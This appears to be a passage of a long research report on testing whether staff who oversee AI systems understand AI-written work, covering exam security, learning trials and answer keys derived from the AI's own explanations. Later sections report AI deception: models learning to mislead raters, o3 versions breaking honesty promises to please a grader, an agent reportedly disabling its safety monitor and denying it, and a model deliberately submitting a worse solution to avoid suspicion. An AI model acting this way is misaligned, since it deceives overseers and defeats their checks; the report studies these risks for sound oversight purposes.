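There is little evidence that the LSAT returned to in-person testing because of AI, though people sometimes cite it as another example of this. LawHub's *Upcoming Changes to the LSAT Process* gives LSAC's stated reason as the security and integrity of the test. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* connects the decision with services that helped people cheat on the remote test in mainland China. LSAC had suspended the online test there in August 2025, after reports of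 what The National Jurist's *LSAC to end remote LSAT starting August 2026 over security concerns* calls widespread, systemic cheating. Organised cheating of this sort can work without AI.

Statistics comparing remote and in-person exams are rare, but GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?* reports one for the LSAT. Remote candidates were about 40% of the total but accounted for most "score holds", results that LSAC delays for an integrity review. If they accounted for at least half of the holds, a remote candidate was at least 1.5 times as likely to have a score held as someone at a test centre. GradPilot is an admissions-advice website, and a hold is not proof of cheating. Remote proctoring may also generate more holds because it records more, including harmless glances and background noise. The figure is consistent with remote exams being less secure, but it doesn't show how much less.

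Two large organisations with years of experience and a lot of private data have decided that remote proctoring isn't secure enough, despite their commercial interest in convenience. Their decisions are meaningful evidence, even though neither has published a cheating rate. The new American bar exam, introduced in July 2026, is also in person by design. Testing at a centre favours the examiner because candidates no longer control the room or the computer.

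### Glasses and calculators

A supervisor checking a test room for phones could easily miss newer devices that provide AI help. Svrluga reports that companies now sell ordinary-looking calculators with a camera and generative AI inside, and that glasses with built-in cameras and AI can supply answers without a professor noticing.

This development helps cheats, but probably less than a take-home exam does. At home, a student can get an answer from a free chatbot in seconds with no risk of being seen. In an exam room, the student has to buy a device in advance, bring it in and use it under observation, with no innocent explanation if a supervisor examines it. Marks fell sharply when Brown's economics students moved to an exam room, which suggests that few of them had found an equally good source of help there. There don't seem to be published figures on how many candidates use such devices,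 so it is hard to tell how quickly this is changing.

Calculators are easier to control, since the examiner can hand out approved ones or set questions that don't need them. Glasses are harder, because many candidates can't read the paper without them, and supervisors would have to inspect each pair and know what to look for. As the electronics get smaller, inspection will become slower and more intrusive. Universities besides Princeton are still moving towards supervision. Stanford began allowing proctored exams in 2026, and the University of Chicago's law school is trying out a ban on devices in its core first-year classes.

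### What the controls cost

Remote proctoring is the most invasive option, since it can put a camera in someone's bedroom and record their screen. Detectors raise a less visible privacy problem because they usually require sending a person's writing to an outside company. Karr and colleagues warn universities to comply with privacy law before uploading students' work. An AI company that asked its engineers to explain an unreleased system would have an even stronger reason not to send their answers to a detector vendor.

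Exam centres avoid most of this but are harder to reach. PQ magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reported that when ACCA announced its change, one student faced a 280-mile round trip for each exam, and others pointed out that Northern Ireland had only one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none. For disabled people, the journey and the unfamiliar room may be a bigger obstacle than the exam. GMAC, which runs the GMAT for business schools, has argued that online exams improve access for disabled people and those who live far from a centre.

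ACCA says it can support disabled candidates at its centres, and Kingsley Napley reports that ACCA will also permit remote exams for medical needs. Such exceptions are fair, but they keep the less secure option available. They could also place suspicion on the wrong people. Once nearly everyone else has moved to a centre, most of those still testing at home will be doing so because of a disability or where they live.

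Heavier monitoring can also damage trust. Namrata Kamdar of Testlify told SHRM Labs that it deters some cheating but produces more false alarms about honest applicants, because ordinary behaviour such as switching tabs starts to look suspicious. Some ACCA students were angry about losing remote exams, while others blamed the cheats. One wrote, "Looks like a minority cheating have ruined it for the rest of us."

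Supervising a test in a room puts the same burden on everyone, since they all have to travel, put their phones away and be watched. Nobody has to answer an accusation unless the supervisor sees something suspicious. With a detector, most people have nothing extra to do, but the few who are flagged, some of them innocent, have to prove that they wrote their own answers. For a short, important test, a supervised room is usually fairer and more secure, provided that people who can't get there have a proper alternative.

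## If AI teaches people before the test, does a pass still show understanding?

Supervision can keep AI out of a test, but an assistant may already have written the code in question, explained it to the engineer, or both. Whether an unaided pass shows understanding depends on what the engineer learned while working with AI and whether the questions would expose what they didn't learn.

Researchers have run trials in which some people do a task with AI, others do it without, and everyone then takes an unaided test. The results conflict, and two of the most informative trials had opposite results even though both gave participants the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

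### Programmers who learned less with AI

After the pilots in which many participants broke the rule against using AI, Shen and Tamkin ran their main trial with 52 programmers. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write both programs in full, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz about Trio, without using AI.

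The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap (p = 0.010). The AI group was not significantly faster on average. However, everyone in it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and diagnose faults, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but the screen recordings suggest a reason. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors while coding, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. The group without AI also ran into far more errors that came from misunderstanding Trio itself, and had to work out the cause.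 The gap in debugging is worrying for overseers, whose job is largely to notice when an AI system's code is wrong.

Shen and Tamkin also used the recordings to sort the AI group by how people had used the assistant.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Asked a question or two, then delegated the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
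| Repeated debugging | Had the assistant check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual questions | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Code, then questions | Had the assistant write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%. Programmers without AI must have averaged roughly two-thirds, given the size of the overall gap. So half of the AI group seem to have learned about as much as those without AI, and the other half account for nearly all of the gap.

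These groups are very small, and the 86% comes from just two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so more capable or curious programmers may have asked more questions and might have scored well anyway. The table therefore can't show that a delegator would have learned more by asking for explanations. Still, the two top scorers began much as the delegators did, so having AI write the code doesn't necessarily prevent someone from understanding it.

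### Students who learned more with AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found a gain instead. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Proctors watched throughout. About half of the students could use AI, and around two-thirds of those did. Everyone then took a five-question multiple-choice test without it. A week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, both unannounced and without AI.

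On the first test, students without AI access averaged 56.3%, and access raised scores by 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely students' scores vary). A week later the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, which is about 0.4 of a question on a ten-question test. This later result could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). Graders who did not know which students had used AI also gave the unaided essays somewhat better marks.

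In the ChatGPT logs, 61% of the AI users treated it as a tutor, 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. The tutor group scored 0.34 standard deviations above students without AI on the first test and 0.24 above them a week later. The group that had AI do the work scored 0.29 above students without AI on the first test, but 0.24 below them a week later. That group had only about six students, so its results are very imprecise.

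Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. AI access increased rule-breaking on the first test by 5.6 percentage points according to the proctors and by 9.6 points according to the students. Each computer in the AI group had a ChatGPT tab open, which may have tempted students to cheat. Excluding students whom proctors saw breaking the rules lowers the gain from 0.28 to 0.24 standard deviations. Excluding those who admitted breaking them lowers it to 0.15, about half the original gain.

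Neither figure is an exact correction for rule-breaking, because the students removed were not a random selection. Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking explains 17% to 22% of the gain. Proctors and students reported no violations in the second session, so its result doesn't have this problem, but it is statistically weaker. The trial is reasonable evidence that ordinary AI help can leave people knowing more, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

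### Why the results differ

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier and larger trial, the one Ansari cites, with secondary-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some of the students practised with a GPT-4 assistant. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that the assistant raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later unaided exam by 17%, compared with students without AI. Another group used a version that offered hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and their exam scores showed no detectable loss.

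The researchers assigned the two versions at random, so this is better evidence that the type of help matters than a comparison of people who chose their own approach. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four, steering people away from having AI do the work raised later test scores, and in the other two it made no clear difference.

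Two trials with fraction problems show how much the set-up can matter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer with almost no effort. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, people who had used it did worse on the remaining problems than people who had worked alone. According to Fan, the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

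*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial, run with 704 adults in August 2026, in which the assistant gave a full answer only if someone explicitly asked for it. In the group given this assistant and no further intervention, fewer than 40% of people ever asked for one. The group averaged 62% on the unaided test, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not significant, but the trial could not rule out a substantial loss.

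Maier and colleagues also told participants that an unaided test was coming. That gave them a reason to learn, which may partly explain why the results differed. Engineers would be in a similar position if they knew, while doing the work, that a comprehension check was coming.

How people use the time AI saves probably matters too. Contractor and Reyes's students spent nearly all their 35 minutes on the task whether or not they had AI. Those with AI spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, by contrast, were paid a fixed fee, so they gained from working fast. People outside a trial can stop if they finish early.

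Observational data fit this explanation. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper on 26,811 Chinese secondary students, whose homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after they adopted AI. Contractor and Reyes add that the exam losses were concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other students scored just as well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a commercial learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, people spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their supervised scores fell while their unsupervised scores rose. Companies adopt AI largely to save time, so their staff may be more like the fast finishers than like the students at Middlebury.

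The type of question is another likely reason. Contractor and Reyes's tests covered facts and concepts, which a good explanation can teach. The mathematics exams required people to solve problems, and Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions required them to find faults. Both take practice, and people get less of it when an assistant supplies the solution. But the trials differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes.

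*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Argentina with a task closer to ordinary office work. In it, 1,174 adults, some with an AI assistant, answered an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Immediately afterwards, they all had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details of the task without AI. The people who had used AI did no worse than the others, and those with less education did slightly better. But only people who had combined heavy AI use with sustained effort of their own gave substantially better answers.

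Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in board-game puzzles in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. People who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better later without it (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked directly for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). Again, people chose their own approach, so effort or ability could explain part of the difference.

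So AI help before a test does not make the test invalid. Shen and Tamkin's quiz showed that people who had produced working programs with AI knew less about the library. A company that judged the same people by their programs would have missed this. The trials used chat assistants, but engineers at AI companies now work largely with agents. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of learning from agents, which need less human participation.

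### Learning and cramming

Psychologists distinguish between how well someone performs during practice and what they have durably learned. Someone who crams, for example, studies intensively just before a test, does well and forgets much of the material soon afterwards. An AI assistant makes cramming easier by producing explanations and practice questions on any subject within minutes. In these trials, people did not use AI to rehearse likely test questions, so the evidence on AI-assisted cramming is indirect.

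The simplest way to separate cramming from learning is to test people after a delay. Fan describes a study by Barcaui (2025) of 120 people, in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied traditionally. The few Middlebury students who had AI do the work seemed to keep up on the first test but fall behind on the second.

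A delayed test doesn't always reveal more about the effect of AI than an immediate one. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), 55 computer science students completed three programming tasks with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group got better marks for their code (89% against 69%) but scored lower on a quiz about what they remembered of it, both immediately (41% against 53%) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%). Both quizzes used the same ten questions, so the first gave students practice for the second.

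An unannounced test detects cramming better, because people who know the date can cram again. But after a long delay, people may also fail because of ordinary forgetting. Middlebury students who never had AI access dropped from 57% to 50% in a week. If a company tests engineers a year after they approved a system, some will fail even though they understood it at the time. The right delay depends on how long the company needs them to be able to oversee the system.

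Even a delayed test can reward memorised answers if its questions are familiar. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) therefore proposes measuring *delayed unaided judgment*, which is how well people judge new claims on unpractised topics, months later and without the assistant. One of its examples is a claim that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial with trained athletes. Many people could apply the rule "check whether the study covered the right people" if told to, but would find it harder to notice unprompted that this is the rule they need.

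The engineer who approved a filter for training data could face the same range of questions:

- **Recall:** What happens to a document whose language the filter can't identify?
- **A new example:** What would the filter do with a page of chemical formulas that contains hardly any words?
- **Fault-finding:** The finished training data contains almost no Faroese. What might have gone wrong?

An engineer who has memorised an assistant's summary can answer the recall question. To answer the question about the new example, they have to realise that the filter may fail to identify a language at all. The fault-finding question doesn't mention the filter, so the engineer has to think of it as a possible cause and then suggest how to check. Of the three questions, this one is closest to what an overseer has to do when something goes wrong.

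People who can find faults may later lose the ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study from several medical centres of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before their centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or working conditions could explain some of the fall. If AI was responsible, a recall quiz would probably not have revealed the problem, because an experienced doctor who overlooks more adenomas can still describe one accurately.

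### How well people judge their own understanding

People who learn with AI may overestimate how well they understand something. This is one reason for caution about asking staff whether they understand a system instead of testing them, even though asking would take much less work. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports a study in which 85 people, mostly students, used one of four chatbots to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. People who learned the concept with an ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 on average, but a researcher gave their explanations an average mark of only 1.90 out of 3. With a chatbot designed to make people reflect more, the average rating was lower (4.32) and the average mark was higher (2.36).

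The study shows that people can feel they understand something very well and still explain it poorly. It can't show that AI made people more overconfident, because everyone used some form of AI. The two scales also aren't directly comparable, and the difference in marks on this task could be due to chance.

Other studies have found overconfidence. Maier and colleagues note that the Turkish students who practised with the unrestricted assistant did not realise they would do worse on the exam. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solving logic problems with AI overestimated their scores by about four points. But the participants in those experiments were judging how well they had done with the assistant's help, not how well they could do alone.

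A manager who judges people by their assisted work can make a similar mistake. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved logic puzzles, and some could have a simulated AI reveal part of the solution for a small penalty. The researchers then used everyone's performance on these puzzles to predict how they would do without help. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who had not.

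But AI does not always make people overconfident. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group rated their learning lower than the other group did, and they were right. Some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Maier and colleagues asked people to predict their test scores and found no significant difference in accuracy between those who had practised with AI and those who had not.

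At Middlebury, AI access raised test scores but had no detectable effect on how much students thought they knew. Students with and without access both guessed that they had got about 37% of the second test right, when the average was 51%. Contractor and Reyes measured a gain of 3.9 percentage points from AI access. Students who had been allowed AI estimated the gain at 3.0 points, while those who had not been allowed it thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5. Experience with AI seems to have made students more realistic about how much it had taught them, but no better at guessing their own scores.

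## What changes when the AI being overseen helps its overseers pass?

In most of the trials of learning with AI, the assistant hadn't helped create what people were learning about. If ChatGPT told a Middlebury student something false about carbon capture, the researchers' answer key would still have been right. An engineer at an AI company may not have an independent answer key. If Claude wrote the training-data filter from the earlier example, explained it and supplied the quiz's answer key, one misunderstanding could affect all three, and the quiz wouldn't reveal it.

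The size of the problem depends on how closely faults in the AI's code are linked to gaps in its explanations. Suppose 10% of its code changes have a serious fault, and 10% come with an explanation that leaves out something serious. If these failures were unrelated, both would occur in only 1% of changes. But an AI that hasn't noticed a fault can't mention it. If every gap in an explanation came from an unnoticed fault, both would occur in 10% of changes.

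Help from the overseen AI makes a score misleading, as ordinary cheating does. It can also make the company too confident in the AI's work, because what looks like a second opinion is the AI's own opinion repeated by a person.

### Four ways the overseen AI can help

If the AI **answers the questions**, it ends up approving its own work. If an engineer repeats Claude's assurance that the filter discards nothing it should keep, the company's records will show that a person confirmed this. Copying a colleague's answer would be just as dishonest, but the colleague might have looked at the filter independently.

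The AI can also **write the explanation** that the engineer studies. Students learning about blockchain from a chatbot can check its account against a textbook. An engineer studying a change that an AI agent has just written may have only the code to check against, and the explanation is meant to save them from reading it. Osano cites research suggesting that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, so even a poor one may discourage them from looking further.

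An AI that **writes or marks the quiz** influences what counts as understanding. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. If they do the same when marking quizzes, an answer that echoes the AI's summary could score higher than a more accurate answer in the engineer's own words.

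The AI's help is hardest to notice when **it has made the work easy to explain**. This is often good, since simple code is easier to check, but it becomes a problem when the summary is simple and the code isn't. For example, the filter's summary might list three simple rules and leave out a fourth, in a separate settings file, that discards documents in unidentified languages.

### AI-written quizzes on AI-written code

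Programmers have already built tools that quiz people on code changes. The software company IslandBytes describes one in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*. When a programmer proposes a change on GitHub, the tool sends the changed lines to Claude, which writes three multiple-choice questions and an answer key. The programmer can't add the change to the shared code until they get all three right. Each quiz typically costs five to ten cents.

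A similar tool, *PR Quiz*, by a programmer called dkamm, tests the person reviewing an AI agent's code. By default, it uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to write the questions and gives the reviewer three attempts and ten minutes. It skips changes of fewer than 100 lines.

These tools may make a careless programmer stop and read, but someone determined to avoid reading still could. The IslandBytes tool checks that the answers come from the programmer's account, but it doesn't check who worked them out, and it allows unlimited retries. It also hides the answer key in the same comment as the questions, using a standard encoding that any programmer or AI agent can reverse.

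Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, immediately pointed out that people would have AI answer the quiz. Some also doubted the answer key. One wrote that the tool "assumes that LLMs know what they're coding", when humans review the code precisely because they may not. This criticism is too sweeping for today's models in general, but it is fair when a quiz covers a change that the model got wrong.

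Both tools generate questions from the code change instead of the AI's summary of it. This helps because the quiz may cover something the summary left out. But the answer key still depends on a model's interpretation of the code. If the same model wrote the change, any misinterpretation may be repeated in the answer key. The IslandBytes tool also sends Claude only the changed lines, so the questions may miss a fault that depends on code elsewhere.

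### What a perfect score shows

A few symbols make the problem clearer:

- *W* is what the system does.
- *E* is the AI's explanation of what it does.
- *S* is what the staff member believes it does.

A quiz with an answer key based on *E* tests whether *S* = *E*. Oversight requires *S* = *W*. If the staff member gets everything right, so that *S* = *E*, then

*S* = *W* if and only if *E* = *W*

But the overseer was supposed to check whether *E* = *W*. The quiz relies on the AI's description of its work being correct, so it can't provide evidence that the description is correct.

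Suppose a change to the filter has 20 important facts. The AI's summary correctly covers 18 of them, leaving out a harmless setting and a serious fault. The quiz has one question on each of the 18 facts. An engineer who studies only the summary can score 18 out of 18 without knowing about the fault. A colleague who reads the code and finds the fault gets the same score, so the quiz can't distinguish between them.

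The result is worse if the summary describes the fault incorrectly instead of leaving it out. It might say that the filter sets aside documents in unidentified languages for review, when the filter deletes them. The quiz now has 19 questions, and the colleague loses a mark for giving the true answer.

| | Summary leaves out the fault | Summary misdescribes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who studied only the summary | 18 out of 18 | 19 out of 19 |
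| Colleague who read the code and found the fault | 18 out of 18 | 18 out of 19 |

A summary written by a human programmer could have the same gaps, and one that covers 18 of 20 facts is still useful.

### Why an explanation may not match the work

An explanation can be wrong because the AI made an honest mistake, because its training rewarded explanations that people like, or because it is deliberately deceiving its overseers.

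**Honest mistakes** are the best documented of these. AI agents that propose code changes usually describe them too, and *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of these proposals had descriptions highly inconsistent with the code. Some described changes that the agent had not made, and others understated how much it had changed. These proposals took 3.5 times as long to merge, which suggests that the mismatches caused reviewers some trouble. The 1.7% figure comes from January 2026, so current agents may do better. But it counts only severe mismatches, and a fully accurate description can still omit a fault.

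Tests may not reveal the mistake either. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests can share assumptions or errors when they come from the same model context. An AI that thinks the filter is supposed to delete documents in unidentified languages may write a test that checks that the filter deletes them. The test would then pass, giving the engineer another reason to believe the explanation.

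**Training that rewards pleasing explanations** could cause more systematic errors. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond using machinery too complicated for people to follow. The owners watch through a camera, but the AI might find a plan that makes the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, so they want to train the AI to answer questions about what is really happening. They can reward correct answers only in simple cases, where people can tell what happened.

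In those cases, two different ways of answering would look equally good. A *direct translator* puts the AI's internal picture of the room into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what it predicts a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the AI does something people can't follow. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Training might even favour the human simulator, because it would also reproduce any mistakes made by the people who label the correct answers.

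A direct translator keeps *E* close to *W*, while a human simulator matches *E* to what the staff member would have believed anyway. The simulator's explanations would probably seem intuitive and be easy to remember, so staff might do particularly well on a quiz about them. Christiano and colleagues described a way training could fail, and did not show that any real assistant works like this.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in practice in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers trained small models this way and gave people three to ten minutes to judge their answers. Once the models were trained, people approved more of their answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. People accepted wrong answers to reading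 questions about 24 percentage points more often, and faulty programs about 18 points more often. The trained programming model wrote less readable code and made fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

These figures are less reliable than they seem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the stories in the reading experiment were cut so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that supplied the ratings during training was never given the stories. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other versions or repeat the tests with people.

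The critique makes it doubtful that ordinary training misleads people as much as Wen and colleagues reported. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in real products trained on users' ratings. The flawed experiment also resembles a situation overseers may face, such as when an engineer rates explanations of code they haven't read. If the rater can't tell whether an answer is true, the model can raise its score only by sounding more convincing.

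More recent evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They gave copies of each version further training on invented documents about what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its output, rewarded. The copies then did a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

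| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. These versions were not the finished product, and the grader was not a human overseer. But a company could easily turn a comprehension check into a kind of grader by training or selecting models according to how often staff passed quizzes on the models' work. That would reward explanations that are easy to learn, whether or not they are complete.

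Evidence of deliberate deception is harder to interpret. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had removed its own safety monitor and then told a programmer that it had not, but the company had no satisfying explanation. Højmark and colleagues cite a clearer case from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos model. After gaining unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, the model submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An engineer could have understood every line of that solution without learning that the model had seen the answers.

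The cause of an AI's errors affects where they are likely to be. Honest mistakes can occur anywhere, so checking a random sample will find some of them. Training that rewards pleasing explanations pushes errors towards places people can't easily check. A deceptive system could put errors wherever it expects nobody to look, including in topics it doesn't expect the quiz to cover.

### Would an overseer notice?

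People have some ability to resist a misleading AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten questions with two possible answers each and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. People chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

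Some of that 46% would have picked the wrong answer anyway. But people working with Claude were less accurate on those questions than people working alone, so Claude did mislead some of them. The experimenters had told them that their partner might not be helpful, which an engineer using a familiar assistant would not normally assume.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions hard enough that people in an initial test got only 47% right, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. Participants then discussed five questions with an AI. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the AI 67% of the time if it had a record of being right and 21% of the time if it had a record of being wrong. Without this feedback, they trusted the AI with the right record 38% of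 the time and the one with the wrong record 48% of the time. The researchers treat the two AIs as equally persuasive without feedback, so people had apparently learned nothing about which one to trust.

An answer key based on the AI's explanation could be worse than no feedback. It would look like the correct answers that helped people in this experiment, but it would mark staff correct whenever they agreed with the AI.

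In both experiments, the researchers instructed the AI to argue for wrong answers, so the results show that people can be misled, not that assistants normally try to mislead them. Both experiments also used general questions, whereas *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people overseeing a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied tests did not reveal.

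Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had done some checking beyond the supplied tests in all but six cases, so laziness was rarely the whole explanation. But the checks were often too general, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. Dissanayake and colleagues note that asking the same agent can look like verification without adding any independent judgment.

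In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should have been zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider what the code ought to do, and reading the agent's account of the code would not necessarily prompt them to do so.

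The 39% is not a general detection rate, because the researchers planted the faults, the tasks mattered little to participants, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It is more informative that people who missed faults were highly confident, since a manager might otherwise rely on staff to say when they are unsure.

### Why overseers still need AI explanations

An overseer who refused all AI help might understand very little. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* reports that the Copilot assistant has carried out more than 60 million code reviews, and that more than one in five reviews on GitHub now involve an agent. A programmer can start a dozen agents in a morning but can't review all the code they produce at the same pace. In the example with 20 facts, an engineer working without the summary might have time to find only eight of them,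 and miss the fault as well.

The argument about *W*, *E* and *S* is an objection to basing the answer key on the AI's explanation. It doesn't imply that staff should avoid the explanation when they study. An engineer can learn 18 facts from a summary and then take a quiz based on a different source.

AI help can also make people better judges. When Claude argued for the right answer in Liu and colleagues' experiment, people were more accurate than those who worked alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a method that does not require the AI to be right. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to questions about a story the human judges could not read. The judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. One likely reason is that each copy had an incentive to point out what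 the other left out.

Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*, the challenge of supervising AI systems that outperform people on most of the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. The experiments are therefore good evidence that evaluators can do better with assistance than without it, but not that the methods work on a large and unfamiliar codebase.

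Better explanations would help too. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 people who review code, found that passing tests and a plausible explanation were not enough for them to trust AI-written changes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes an assistant that links every answer to the lines of code that support it. A reviewer could then check each statement in *E* against *W* without reading the whole program. But the links could not show what the explanation had left out, because they would be attached only to statements it made.

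### Restoring independence

A developer quoted in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) stated the usual rule: "you must not have a GenAI system to evaluate itself". A company could follow it by using a different model, taking answers from the running system or having people check some of the work themselves.

The cheapest option is to have one model write the code and **a different model**, preferably from another developer, write the questions. The second model has to read the code itself, because if it sees only the first model's summary, it will miss whatever the summary leaves out. Even then, the two models may share some misconceptions, since they were probably trained on much of the same public code and text. An AI company may also be unwilling to send unreleased code to a competitor's model.

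The company also has to act on what the second model finds. According to *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025), 60% of valid review comments from people led to code changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments from AI tools. Those tools are now old, but the gap suggests a correct warning from an AI tool can be easy to ignore.

**Running the system** provides answers that don't depend on any model's description. An examiner could choose 50 documents, including some in Faroese, ask the engineer which ones the filter will keep, and then check the predictions against the filter's output. The examiner doesn't need to know about the fault in advance, because it will show up when a Faroese document disappears.

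Running the system tests only the inputs that somebody tries. In the refund task, a test with a cancelled charge would have looked relevant but revealed nothing. If the overseen AI chooses the inputs or reports the results, the test is no longer independent. Running the system also shows only what it does, so a person still has to recognise that deleting Faroese documents is wrong. Some systems, such as a training process that takes weeks, are impractical to run for a quiz. If the AI is sufficiently capable and deceptive, the output might be no more trustworthy than the camera feed in Christiano and colleagues' example.

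**Human spot checks** compare the explanation with the code directly. Suppose that 5% of summaries hide a serious fault, and experienced engineers read the code behind 20 randomly chosen summaries. The sample has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty change. But if the engineers notice such faults only 39% of the time, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, their chance of finding one falls to about 33%. Engineers with more time would probably do better. Checking more changes would also help, but it would use up time that AI was meant to save.

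Spot checks also depend on the company keeping people who can read code well. Advanced programmers in the study resolved 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Engineers doing a spot check should probably read the code before the AI's summary, because if the summary confidently describes three rules, they have little reason to look for a fourth.

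## Which test formats stay valid when AI help is available?

Before choosing between an essay, an interview and a quiz, an organisation that sets a comprehension check has to decide whether people may use AI during it. Even a well-designed test is misleading if people have more or less help during the test than they will have when their understanding matters.

### With AI or without it?

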